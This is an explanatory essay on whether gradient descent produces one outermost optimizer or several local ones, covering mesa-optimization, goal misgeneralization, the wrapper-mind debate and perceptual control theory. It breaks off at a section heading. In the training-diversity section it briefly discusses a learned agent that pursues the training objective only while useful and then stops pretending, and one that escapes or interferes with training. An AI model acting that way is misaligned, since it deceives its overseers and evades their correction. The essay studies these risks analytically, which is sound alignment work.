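# Would Gradient Descent Produce One Overarching Optimizer or Many Local Ones?

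## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and run gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Some networks trained this way behave as if they had goals. They win board games, steer robots through buildings, or work through programming jobs that take hundreds of steps.

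Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about what produces purposeful behaviour. On one view, a single process at the top of the network chooses every action to serve one objective. On other views, the behaviour comes from several parts with their own limited objectives, and no single process governs everything.

"Global" and "local" here describe how much of a system an objective governs. A global optimizer, or outermost optimizer, is a single process that directs everything else in the system toward one objective. A local optimizer is a part of the system that pursues something limited, such as holding one temperature steady. These meanings differ from those in calculus, where a global minimum is the lowest point of a function and a local minimum is the bottom of a nearby dip. Gradient descent is local in the calculus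 sense because each step uses only the slope at the current point, but it could still produce a network with one outermost optimizer.

### What gradient descent fixes and what it leaves open

Write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, averaged over the training examples. One step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

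The term $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. Each step therefore shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats the step thousands or millions of times. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, the loss is roughly the negative of the expected reward.

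In the plain case, the loss depends on the parameters $\theta$ only through the network's outputs on the training examples, so two settings of $\theta$ that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if the network computes the outputs differently. In this sense, as far as training succeeds, it determines what a network does on its training data but leaves open how the network does it.

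Gradient descent does favour some internal designs over others, though. Two networks with equal outputs can have different gradients, so the starting point, the architecture and the path taken during training all make some designs easier to reach than others. Engineers also often penalise large parameters, which affects the internal design directly. People disagree about which designs these biases favour. Some argue that they favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of stored responses.

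Some of the freedom is harmless. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) notes that swapping hidden units changes the list of parameters but leaves the function the same on every input. The freedom that matters affects a network's outputs away from the training data. In *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten networks with different random starting points learned to match a one-dimensional curve over a limited interval. Their outputs agreed on that interval and tended to diverge beyond it, at all three interval widths tested.

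Networks that perform equally well can also differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks with different training histories through a shared final phase of training. Sixteen pairs reached matching accuracy. In those pairs, the paper's score for remaining differences in internal representation averaged 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), and the two networks disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. These networks made predictions and took no actions, so the result doesn't show how goals would be organized inside a network.

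The standard name for this looseness is underspecification. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that when two equally good networks behave differently outside training, it is because their internal algorithms differ. They have not proved this, but it is hard to see what else would explain the difference when the inputs are the same.

### Optimizers, search and control

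Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter settings and scores them by the loss. The paper calls it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search of this kind, the network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), or more plainly a learned optimizer.

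Each of the two optimizers has its own objective. Engineers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is learned in training and is whatever the learned search uses to score its options. The two objectives need to agree only well enough for good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with training mazes in which every door is red. An agent that earns reward for reaching doors might learn to seek either doors or red things. No training maze distinguishes these goals, but a maze with blue doors would.

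"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer did the optimizing. The paper therefore separates the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the one an observer would infer from watching the system act. Every object has a behavioral objective, if only the trivial one of doing exactly what it does, so finding one doesn't show whether the object runs a search internally.

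Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs an optimization process, and they warn readers against picturing a sub-agent inside it. Whether there is one optimizer or many is a question about the network's parts, so "learned optimizer" has to cover a part of a network as well as the whole. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Much of the later disagreement is about how search and coherent objectives are related.

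Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, questioned whether the definition should stop at search. He sorts optimization into two clusters, selection and control. Selection, his word for search, can try any option in a space and evaluate it directly, and only the final choice matters. Gradient descent is an example, since the bad networks it tries along the way don't matter if it ends with a good one. Control has only one attempt, so every action affects the result. His prototype is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly ten paths and keep the best. A thermostat is simpler still. It compares the temperature with a set value, which engineers call the reference signal, and corrects any difference without comparing possible futures.

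A system can combine selection and control. A chess program acts as a controller over the whole match, but it chooses each move by running a search, which is a form of selection. Demski admits that the line between the two is blurry, and he tries several ways of making it exact without finding one that satisfies him. The best candidate separates optimization that only has to end well from optimization that has to go well throughout, but evolution is plainly selection and looks more like the second kind. He finally suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

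John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws the distinction differently, by whether the optimizing happens in a model of the world or in the world itself. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile without going over a reference weight. They can compare rocks on a balance one at a time, or weigh every rock once, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The steps are nearly identical. The spreadsheet takes more work, but it can be used later for questions that nobody had in mind during the weighing. The balance requires fewer assumptions and avoids errors from wrong entries.

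Even "search" is less clear than it sounds. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that people rarely list candidate solutions and score them. A chess player, for example, looks for threats, which rule out whole classes of moves at once. A network might learn to search in the same way, and an investigator who looked inside it for a list of candidate plans would then miss the search.

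Demski later proposed that controllers should count as learned optimizers too. His *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes mesa-searchers, which run an internal search, from mesa-controllers, a wider class that includes any learned strategy that steers effectively toward an objective. His main reason for counting controllers is that a controller is as worrying as an equally effective searcher. He also sees no natural place to draw the line between search and other methods. They form a continuum that runs from brute-force enumeration to heuristic search, then to methods like binary search that exploit the structure of a problem, then to calculus, which finds the answer without trial and error, and finally to decision trees and lookup tables.

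Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, fairly objected that this includes every competent policy, where a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. Demski answered by requiring that the policy not be totally "myopic". This would exclude a system that answers each question well and steers toward nothing beyond the answer, though he had no settled definition of myopia. The wide usage is still better for asking whether there is one optimizer or many, because the narrow usage would settle part of the question by definition. Under the narrow usage, a network made up entirely of thermostat-like parts would contain no optimizers.

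### A warehouse robot with four possible insides

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot in simulation. The robot earns reward for each parcel it carries to the loading dock, and the shift ends early if its battery runs flat. In every training run the aisles are clear, the dock is on the east wall, and the charger stands so close to the usual route that delivering and charging never get in each other's way. By the end of training the robot does both jobs almost perfectly. Its network might work in any of these ways:

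- One outermost optimizer runs everything. The network holds a map of the warehouse and a single score, the number of parcels delivered by the end of the shift. It generates plans, predicts their results and carries out the best one. It charges the battery only because a flat robot delivers nothing.
- A control hierarchy runs the robot, on the model that perceptual control theory proposes for living things. One high-level controller works to keep the number of waiting parcels at zero, and another works to keep the battery near 70%. Neither drives the wheels. Both act by setting the reference signal of a position controller below them, which sets one for heading, and so on down to wheel speed.
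- Several drives switch on in different contexts. Shard theory calls them shards. A parcel on the tray activates a pull toward the east wall, and a low battery reading activates a pull toward the charger. The stronger pull wins, and no part of the network considers the shift as a whole.
- Optimizers sit inside one another. An outer process picks the next job every few minutes. Inside it a route planner runs many times a second with an objective of its own, the shortest travel time to the current destination. Parcels and battery charge play no part in that inner objective.

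These are simplified cases, and a real network could mix them. On the training floor, all four robots load a parcel, drive east, unload, and stop at the charger when the battery runs low. Their behavior and rewards are the same, so the training record gives no reason to prefer one account over another.

### Three changes to the warehouse

Now a pallet falls across the main aisle. The outermost optimizer marks the obstacle on its map and plans again, and it can check whether the detour leaves enough charge for the next parcel. The nested design finds a detour just as fast, but its route planner considers only travel time, so it may choose a quick route up a ramp that drains the battery unless the outer process catches this. In the control hierarchy, the position controller registers an error that isn't shrinking and keeps driving the robot toward the dock. Unless another controller handles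 obstacles, the robot may sit against the pallet with its wheels turning. The robot with drives gets around the pallet if training happened to leave it with a response to blocked paths.

Planning is not always better here. Wentworth's rocks example can count for or against planning, and a robot that plans from an outdated map can fail where one that only senses and corrects would get past the pallet.

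Next the company moves the dock to the north wall. The robot's response depends first on whether its planning is retargetable, meaning that it can take a new destination while the rest of it stays the same. NicholasKees and janus expect this of any general-purpose search, because such a search has to take its target as an input. Both robots that plan could head north at once, but they will do so only if their objective concerns the dock. If training left the outermost optimizer with the objective of getting parcels to the east wall, it will efficiently carry them there even though the dock has moved. A controller whose target is a fixed position makes the same mistake, while one that reduces its distance to a dock it can see will follow the dock. The robot with drives might set off east and then change course when the dock comes into view. This change therefore shows more about what an objective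 refers to than about how many objectives there are.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training permits this mistake. In its example, a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, and it may learn to go to the corner instead. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the right goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average score training may stop, with scores running from 0 to 1. A robot that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each situation where the goals differ and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can end on that robot. In the warehouse, if the dock stood elsewhere in one training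 run out of a thousand and training could stop 0.001 below the best average score, training could still produce the east-wall robot.

The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training method avoids the problem. In this method, an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the robot falls furthest short of the best possible score, so it would soon move the dock. But the guarantee covers only performance, so any of the four designs would satisfy it if it scored well enough.

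In the last case, the two aims conflict. Parcels pile up while the battery is at 15% and the only working charger is at the far end of the building. The outermost optimizer compares plans by the number of parcels each would deliver. It might make one more delivery and then charge, but if it predicts that the shift will end in five minutes, it will let the battery die. In the control hierarchy, the two high-level controllers set different target positions for the same lower controller, and the robot may hover halfway between dock and charger until one error outgrows the other. With drives, the choice can depend on something as minor as whether a parcel is in view. The nested design trades off the aims as consistently as its outer process does, but it makes errors when the fastest route uses more charge than that process allowed for.

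Of the three changes, the conflict bears most directly on whether there is one optimizer or many, because it tests whether the agent trades parcels against charge on a single scale. Even consistent trade-offs would not prove that there is an outermost optimizer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some on one object and most on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects, in 276 pairings. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between such objects, but when Brown and Young gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted in 89.7% of cases which object of an unseen pair an agent would reach more often. A few fixed attractions to certain shapes and colours could produce such orderly preferences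 without any search.

The same experiment shows why predicting an agent's behavior takes some account of its internals as well as its training record. Attractions that the agents acquired in the first stage persisted after the second, even toward features that the second stage did not reward, so someone who knew only the latest task would have predicted the wrong choices. Knowing what an agent believes about its surroundings helps only if one also knows its goal, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals can be indistinguishable in training but lead to different behavior afterwards.

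How much an inspector can predict from one discovery about a system depends on which of the four accounts is true. If a single objective governs the robot, an inspector who knows that objective and what the robot knows can predict how it will behave with the pallet, the dock and the battery, and can expect it to pursue even a wrong objective competently. If drives govern it, the inspector has to test each situation separately, because a good result with the pallet gives little assurance about the battery.

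## The case for a single outermost optimizer

Much writing about the dangers of advanced AI assumes a system governed by one objective. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) describes such a system and calls it a "wrapper-mind". It has one terminal goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, and nothing it learns can change that goal. An outermost loop, wrapped around the rest of the system, serves the goal by selecting which of the system's capabilities to use and when.

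nostalgebraist introduced the name in order to attack the idea. He contrasted a wrapper-mind with an AI more like himself, one that could be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, and said he couldn't imagine that wrapper-minds were inevitable. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, Vladimir Nesov replied that they are the best kind of system for achieving goals, humanity's included. If the fixed goal were one that people endorsed, he argued, the structure would be an advantage.

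Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who defends the idea, describes a wrapper-mind as a general-purpose problem-solver connected to an unchanging value function, or rule for scoring outcomes. Ruthenis expects this outermost optimizer to choose the main features of a plan and leave the rest to learned routines, much as someone who decides to make coffee doesn't plan each muscle movement. The warehouse robot's wheels could run on thermostat-like controllers and it would still have one outermost optimizer, as long as everything below the planner served the parcel count. Delegation also reduces the computation needed for search.

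### Search that accepts any goal

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) begins *What's General-Purpose Search* with the job of someone he knows. Over a couple of years, the man's tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and settling neighbors' complaints about a party. Most of the tasks came up only once, yet he did them decently. Wentworth concludes that people have some general ability to work out a plan for a given goal.

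He calls the planning part of this ability general-purpose search. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Gathering information, updating beliefs and carrying out the plan are separate abilities. The search has to handle a wide range of realistic problems, but it need not solve every problem that someone could state, because that would be computationally hopeless.

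Wentworth argues that search can be efficient because each step can rule out many plans at once, like the chess player's look for threats. Many of his readers had pictured search as listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, and so thought it too inefficient for training to produce. He gives the example of a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store. They first look for a gap in the calendar, because time is scarce, and leave the choice of store for later, because there are stores everywhere. They then realize that frozen food has to go straight home, so the gap should come at the end of the day. Standard route-finding programs also avoid listing whole routes. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, they work out how to reach places on the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, and use rough estimates to decide which of these to explore.

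Getting to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem, so a planner that takes its goal as an input can call itself with Sacramento in place of Seattle, which a planner built only for Seattle could not do. Wentworth thinks this favors retargetable planners, because breaking problems into smaller ones is useful almost everywhere and a single retargetable planner can handle all the pieces.

There is an obvious difficulty. Efficient search relies on heuristics, and heuristics are specialized. Straight-line distance helps with road trips but is useless for moderating an online debate. Wentworth gives two ways around this:

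- A system can generate heuristics by a general method. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains and using its solution as a guide to the full one. Ignore the walls of a maze, for instance, and the shortest route is a straight line. Someone in the real maze can then try first the passages that bring them closer to the exit in a straight line.
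- Many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. Finding a free slot first is a good rule for anyone with a full calendar, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a film. A system can therefore learn such rules once and use them for goals it has never had before.

The last step is that a system trained on a wide variety of problems has to be general to do well. Wentworth also expects training to favor compact solutions, and a few general parts are more compact than many special ones. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ruthenis argued that the environment favors generality too, because agents often meet situations for which they cannot have memorized even a roughly correct response. When failure in such a situation is fatal, only agents that can work out a new response survive. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this in his post.

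Ivan Vendrov had argued earlier that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he said the point about general methods for producing heuristics had shifted his view substantially. But he thought recursion favors search only in recurrent networks, which can run the same part repeatedly, and not in transformers, the design behind most language models. This restriction has weakened since 2022, because many language models now write out intermediate steps and read them back, which lets them repeat a computation.

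Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad because it seems to cover a standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a problem and returns the best answer without comparing alternatives. Leon Lang asked whether the small problems still have to be solved by trying candidates. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine for small problems but fails on large ones, so most of the work is reducing the large problem to small ones.

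If training does produce such a planner, the planner still needs a goal from somewhere, and it can pursue almost any goal. In the warehouse robot, a full tray could set the destination to the dock and a low battery could set it to the charger, with no process above them to rank the two. Retargetability makes this arrangement easier to build. Wentworth concludes that there is a relatively high chance of agent-like internal structure, such as a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective, but a network could contain that module and still have no outermost optimizer.

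### One target across very different situations

Ruthenis's own argument is about where the goal comes from. Let $R$ be the objective that training rewards. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Each update leaves the system needing less correction, on average, than it did before. Training therefore tends toward systems that $R$ gives no further reason to change.
2. In a narrow environment, stored responses are enough. A calculator needs no goals to do arithmetic. In a richer environment, a collection of drives may do, if their combined effect stays close to what $R$ rewards.
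3. If training keeps moving the system between very different situations, some of them entirely new, any substitute for $R$ will come apart from $R$ somewhere. The system then scores badly and training changes it.
4. Memory is limited, so the system can't store a response for every situation. It has to produce new heuristics as it goes. Something has to aim that process at $R$ and override old heuristics once they stop serving $R$.
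5. Some situations leave the system with few resources or little chance of success. Effort that it spends there on other goals lowers its score, so training removes those goals, and removes them faster the more they distract.

If every step holds, training ends with an outer loop that pursues $R$ and nothing else. Ruthenis presents this as the direction in which training pushes and doesn't expect a clean wrapper-mind. He accepts that collections of drives are a real stage in the development of agents, and that training may stop partway or have a surprising result.

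Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because varied training can improve the cues that drives respond to without producing an optimizer that controls them. If the company trained the robot in a new building every time, with the dock in a new place, a pull toward the east wall would soon disappear. But a pull toward anything that looks like a dock could replace it, and the robot would still run on drives.

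Critics also called the argument circular. If an agent has some goal other than $R$, a defender of the argument can answer that the training wasn't diverse enough, and "diverse enough" then means whatever produces an agent that pursues $R$. Ruthenis granted that his idealized training process may have been the wrong way to put it. He restated the condition to say that an environment is diverse enough if it is so varied that no set of heuristics that fits in the agent's memory could handle it. This version is better because someone could in principle check it without first looking at the agent's goals.

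The restated condition is good reason to think the agent needs some way to produce new heuristics, but it doesn't settle where in the agent that process sits. One critic asked why a collection of drives couldn't call on it when needed. A learned reaction to strange surroundings might trigger deliberate thought, which would produce new heuristics for the agent's current goals. The drives would then carry on as before, with those heuristics added. Ruthenis had said that this process must sit above any given heuristic because it has to suppress heuristics that go wrong. But he was unsure whether it would be a fixed wrapper or an emergent property of the drives, and he expected something more convoluted than either.

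Another critic pointed out that a collection of drives that handles every training situation perfectly also leaves training nothing to correct. Ruthenis replied by asking whether such a collection could differ from an optimizer for $R$. It acts as one if it always steers toward $R$, and if it sometimes fails to, it scores worse and gradient descent should improve it, provided that a series of small improvements leads from one design to the other. He gives no reason to think that such a series usually exists, and gradient descent won't reach a better design if every small step toward it makes the score worse.

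### What training can select and correct

Even an outer loop that emerged from diverse training might pursue a correlate of $R$, as the east-wall robot does. Critics pointed out that a capable agent with such a goal could work out what $R$ is and pursue it for as long as that was useful, and that training could not separate it from an agent that cared about $R$.

Ruthenis answered that this agent has in effect become an optimizer for $R$, except in some set of situations where it would stop pretending. More diverse training, he argued, shrinks that set. In the mouse example, he expects that enough variety would lead the mouse to look for cheese rather than for the corner where cheese usually was, even in a maze with strange geometry and an alien kind of cheese. The critic doubted that the set would shrink to nothing in practice. That might take a trillion training episodes, the critic argued,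 and an agent that understood its own situation might escape the training process long before then. Constant change might also prevent any stable goal from forming.

The critic is more convincing about what the goal would be, and Ruthenis himself says that giving a wrapper-mind a chosen goal is very difficult. But the objection doesn't count against a single outermost optimizer, because a robot that devotes everything it has to getting parcels to the east wall still has one.

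A different objection does bear on structure. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine much of what it is trained on, and training can correct only its behavior in situations it encounters. A robot that never enters the north half of a building gets no correction for how it would behave there. An agent that stops exploring, avoids certain rewards, or breaks out of training altogether will also need few corrections, whatever its goals and however they are organized. The tendency in step 1 therefore has many possible end points besides an optimizer for $R$.

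Ruthenis replied that he expects general planning to appear well before an agent can interfere with its own training, which would give training time to redirect the planner. He compared this to humans, who spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers and were still subject to natural selection. But the comparison also counts against him, because natural selection had all that time and a wide range of environments, and it produced planning that people can direct at almost any goal. His critic suggested that a mutation fixing human planning on genetic success might well have spread, but that small genetic changes probably couldn't produce one. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, while evolution changes a brain only through its genes, so the human case doesn't settle the matter. It is still the closest thing to a real test of the diversity argument, and its result is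 evidence against an outer loop aimed at the training objective.

### What hard problems require

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since long before deep learning, approaches planning by asking what anything must do to solve hard problems. He and Ngo argued about this in writing in September 2021. Yudkowsky has asked readers not to call any one of his replies there his main argument, since he chose them to address Ngo's particular doubts.

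He described a class of problems with a common form. Let $x$ be a candidate solution, such as a plan or a design. A result function $F$ gives what would happen if someone carried it out, and a scoring function $S$ gives how good that result is. The problem is to find an $x$ for which

$$S(F(x)) \text{ is high}$$

For a bridge, $x$ is the design, $F(x)$ is how the bridge behaves under traffic and wind, and $S$ is high for bridges that stay up. Only a tiny share of possible designs score well, and for a new kind of bridge there is no stored answer to copy. Whatever finds a good design must in some way select designs by their consequences. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would learn something very new about intelligence if problems he thought had this form turned out not to be search problems.

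He also expects the ability to carry over from one subject to another. A system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He thinks that proving theorems, making tools and manipulating people have far more in common than they seem to. The human brain has a visual cortex but no region for designing cars, yet people design them. In Shah's (2022) summary of the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, developers will come first to consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions by their expected results, because it is the simplest way to get plans that change the world a great deal.

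Ngo doubted that ability and goals are so closely tied. He imagined an AI trained only to prove theorems, which might far surpass people at mathematics without having any goals about the outside world. He also cited GPT-3, then a leading language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 worked by combining huge numbers of memorized shallow patterns, and he suspected that making such models larger would not be enough for general intelligence. But he conceded that, under his model of intelligence, a shallow system with enough memory and search might prove a famous open problem such as the ABC conjecture.

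In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo added that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. This record is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular task needs deep general reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can yet do with narrow methods. GPT-3 is also weak evidence about newer models, because it learned mainly by predicting text, while developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks.

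Even if Yudkowsky is right that hard problems require selection by consequences, the scoring function $S$ could change from one problem to the next. A theorem prover might choose each step for its effect on the proof, then start on another theorem with a new target, and have no objective that covers both. Yudkowsky's argument, like Wentworth's, gives strong reason to expect search somewhere in a very capable system, but not much reason to expect that one search directs the whole system.

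### People as a counterexample

People are the most capable general problem-solvers anyone has studied, and they don't seem to be governed by a fixed goal. nostalgebraist points out that they come to love things they had never heard of, lose their faith and sometimes regain it. He thinks values must be open to revision, like beliefs, because the things we care about are part of our picture of the world, which can be wrong. He describes human abilities as tools that work for many goals and need no wrapper to direct them.

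Some replies explain the changes as compatible with a fixed goal. Charlie Steiner, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, observed that the universe moves even though the laws of physics are fixed, so a fixed goal can allow for any amount of change. Another commenter suggested that many human values have the form "do what the people I admire do". On this view, someone with such a value whose conduct changes has learned something new about the people they admire and still follows the same rule.

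This reply is too broad. If every change of mind counts as obeying some deeper, unchanging rule, then every system has a fixed goal, and an inspector would learn nothing from knowing that a robot has one. An example from another commenter, Darcey, shows how the distinction between fixed and changeable goals can be unclear. A machine has the fixed instruction to maximize paperclips but must learn from people what a paperclip is. It might conclude that paperclips are for holding paper together, and that it therefore needs to keep both paper and people in existence. Its behavior depends heavily on what people tell it, even though its instruction never changes.

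Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argued the other side in the same discussion of nostalgebraist's post. A parent may say they love their child unconditionally, but would probably feel differently if a machine turned the child's brain into Napoleon's. Turner thinks the love was only ever active when the child had certain features, so he would say the parent had described it wrongly, not that the parent's values had changed.

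Ruthenis grants that humans are not wrapper-minds but says they have the machinery to be. In any single stretch of deliberate planning, a person works toward one target as a wrapper-mind would, and someone who badly wants to earn a first million can keep this up for a long time if their willpower allows. Most people instead switch targets all the time, and he thinks they value being able to. This description of people seems right, and it fits a planner that serves different motives at different times at least as well as it fits an unfinished wrapper-mind.

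The ability to revise one's goals doesn't guarantee humane ones, either. Donald Hobson, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, then maximizes staples. This AI isn't a wrapper-mind, because its goal depends on experience, but people still wouldn't want it in charge.

### Acting like one optimizer and being built as one

The arguments so far mix two claims. The first is that a capable system will behave as though it pursues one objective in every situation. The second is that its internal structure includes an outermost optimizer. Ruthenis infers the second from the first when he says he can't see how an agent could keep pursuing the same target across very diverse situations unless its outer loop pointed at that target.

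This kind of inference fails in classical mechanics. The path of a thrown ball can be calculated step by step from the forces on it, or all at once as the path that makes a quantity called the action stationary (usually a minimum). Both methods give the same path, but nothing in the ball compares paths. A commenter called interstice used this example in reply to nostalgebraist's post, arguing that a mature civilization of many human-like minds might reach a bargain and then act just as some wrapper-mind would, without containing one. Quintin Pope similarly argued that the best consistent policy for a person with many values would look like a negotiated settlement among them, with no single value dominant.

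Exact laws keep the ball on its path, though, and a collection of learned drives has nothing so reliable to keep it on course. If a system kept pursuing one objective in situations very unlike any in its training, that would be real evidence that some process directs it toward that objective, even if the process were spread across many parts. The evidence would be much weaker if the situations resembled those in training.

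Yudkowsky prefers to postpone the question of structure. After he and Ngo published their conversation, a reader distinguished "outcome pumps", which reliably bring about certain results, from consequentialists, which do so by predicting and comparing results internally. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to talk only about powerful outcome pumps at first and leave how they work internally for later. That order makes sense for judging how dangerous a system is in situations people already have in mind, but how a trained network works internally matters for predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

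Nesov distinguishes both of these claims from a third, that advanced systems without a wrapper structure would eventually build wrapper-minds or become them. If so, the structure could arise even if gradient descent never produced it. Turner was unconvinced that gradient descent would produce it. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, he asked Nesov why anyone should expect learned optimizers with a single, always-active goal when, as far as he could tell, nobody had ever observed one. He also offered to bet on what researchers would find inside trained policies.

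## The case for a hierarchy of feedback controllers

The arguments for an outermost optimizer mostly assume that reaching a goal requires some process that compares possible results. William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, proposed a simpler mechanism for people and animals in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He argued that the basic unit of the nervous system is a feedback loop like the one in a thermostat, and that layers of these loops produce everything from a tense muscle to a political conviction. He called this perceptual control theory. Because it is a theory of living things, applying it to trained networks requires a further argument about what gradient descent can easily build.

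### One loop, with numbers

Take the warehouse robot as it creeps toward the dock. Its lowest controller perceives the robot's speed, $p$, and compares it with a reference signal, $r$, of 10 cm per second. The motor then adds speed in proportion to the difference. How strongly it reacts depends on a number called the gain, $G$. The floor slopes downhill and would roll the robot at 5 cm per second with the motor off, so there is a disturbance, $d$, of 5. Two equations describe the loop:

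$$\text{output} = G(r - p), \qquad p = \text{output} + d$$

Putting the first into the second gives $p = G(r - p) + d$, and collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{Gr + d}{1 + G}$$

With a gain of 50, $p = 505/51$, or about 9.9. The motor supplies 4.9 of that and the slope supplies the rest. On a level floor, the motor would supply the whole speed of about 9.8. The slope therefore halves the motor's contribution but changes the speed by only 0.1.

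Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, put this as a general rule: control systems control their input and let their output vary. The robot keeps its perceived speed steady, but someone who watched only the motor would see it react to slopes and might mistake that reaction for the robot's behavior. In a living thing, Powers added, processes inside the organism set the reference signal, which can also be called a "purpose". He thought psychologists had missed this because engineers' diagrams labelled the reference signal "input", since a machine's user sets it with a dial, and psychologists took the label to mean a stimulus from outside.

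The formula gives the speed once the loop has settled, and Powers assumed it settles quickly. But a real motor can't jump to a new output. Suppose it moves 1% of the way toward the output the first equation requires at each step. When the robot rolls from level floor onto the slope, its speed jumps to 14.8, then falls to 12.3, 11.1 and 10.5 on its way to 9.9. If the motor moved more than about 4% of the way at each step, the speed would overshoot by more with every correction. High gain makes a controller accurate but also easier to destabilize.

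### Controllers that set other controllers' targets

A second controller, placed above the first, measures the distance to the dock and has a reference of zero. It can affect the motor only by setting the first controller's speed reference, which it sets to one tenth of the remaining distance.

| Distance to dock (cm) | Speed reference $r$ (cm/s) | Motor's contribution (cm/s) | Speed $p$ (cm/s) |
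|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1 | −3.9 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −4.9 | 0.1 |
| −1 | −0.1 | −5.0 | 0 |

The robot brakes smoothly and stops one centimetre past the dock, where the motor's force exactly balances the pull of the slope. At each moment the system does two subtractions and two multiplications. No part of it represents a route, predicts an arrival or compares one approach with another, though an observer might think it had planned its approach. In the terms of Demski's *Selection vs Control*, both levels are control rather than selection.

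The upper controller also needs no information about the slope or the motor. A commenter on *Behavior*, Vaniver's 2015 summary of Powers's book on the forum LessWrong, used this feature to distinguish Powers's hierarchy from the subsumption architecture, a layered design for robots that Rodney Brooks introduced in the 1980s. In Brooks's design, a higher layer overrides the layers below it. If the robot meets an obstacle, the avoidance layer suspends the walking layer and drives the legs itself. In Powers's hierarchy, the avoidance controller changes the reference for direction, and the walking controllers keep running. The same avoidance controller could also steer a robot on wheels.

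Powers proposed that people have nine levels of control. The first controls the tension in a muscle, the second combines muscles into movements such as flexing a wrist, and the third holds the joints in a configuration. The fourth controls change, as when a singer raises a note at a steady rate, and the fifth runs sequences such as walking. Above these he put relationships, programs, principles and finally "system concepts", such as a scientist's whole idea of what an organism is. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) explains his further proposal that reference signals are recordings of past perceptions, which higher levels retrieve from memory. If so, a controller can aim only at something like what it has perceived before.

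The blogger Scott Alexander gives a good example of the middle levels in *Book Review*, his critical review of the book. A driver keeps a steady gap to the car in front without thinking about it. When the road is icy, an accident-risk controller sets a longer gap, and the gap controller then changes the target tension in the driver's foot.

Vaniver expected little argument about the first five levels and called the rest speculative. Alexander was harsher about the upper levels. He wrote that controlling a gap is easy to understand, but controlling for communism is much harder to make sense of. Powers's test for whether a system controls a variable is to disturb the variable and see whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance. If Lenin controls for communism, hiding his pen should make him do something else for the cause. But if he doesn't, a defender can say he was really controlling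 for social status, so Alexander concluded that nobody could ever refute the theory's upper levels.

This complaint is fair for a theory of people. It is weaker for a trained network, because a researcher can list the candidate variables in advance, disturb each one by a known amount and rule out any that the network doesn't correct.

### Conflict, and how the hierarchy learns

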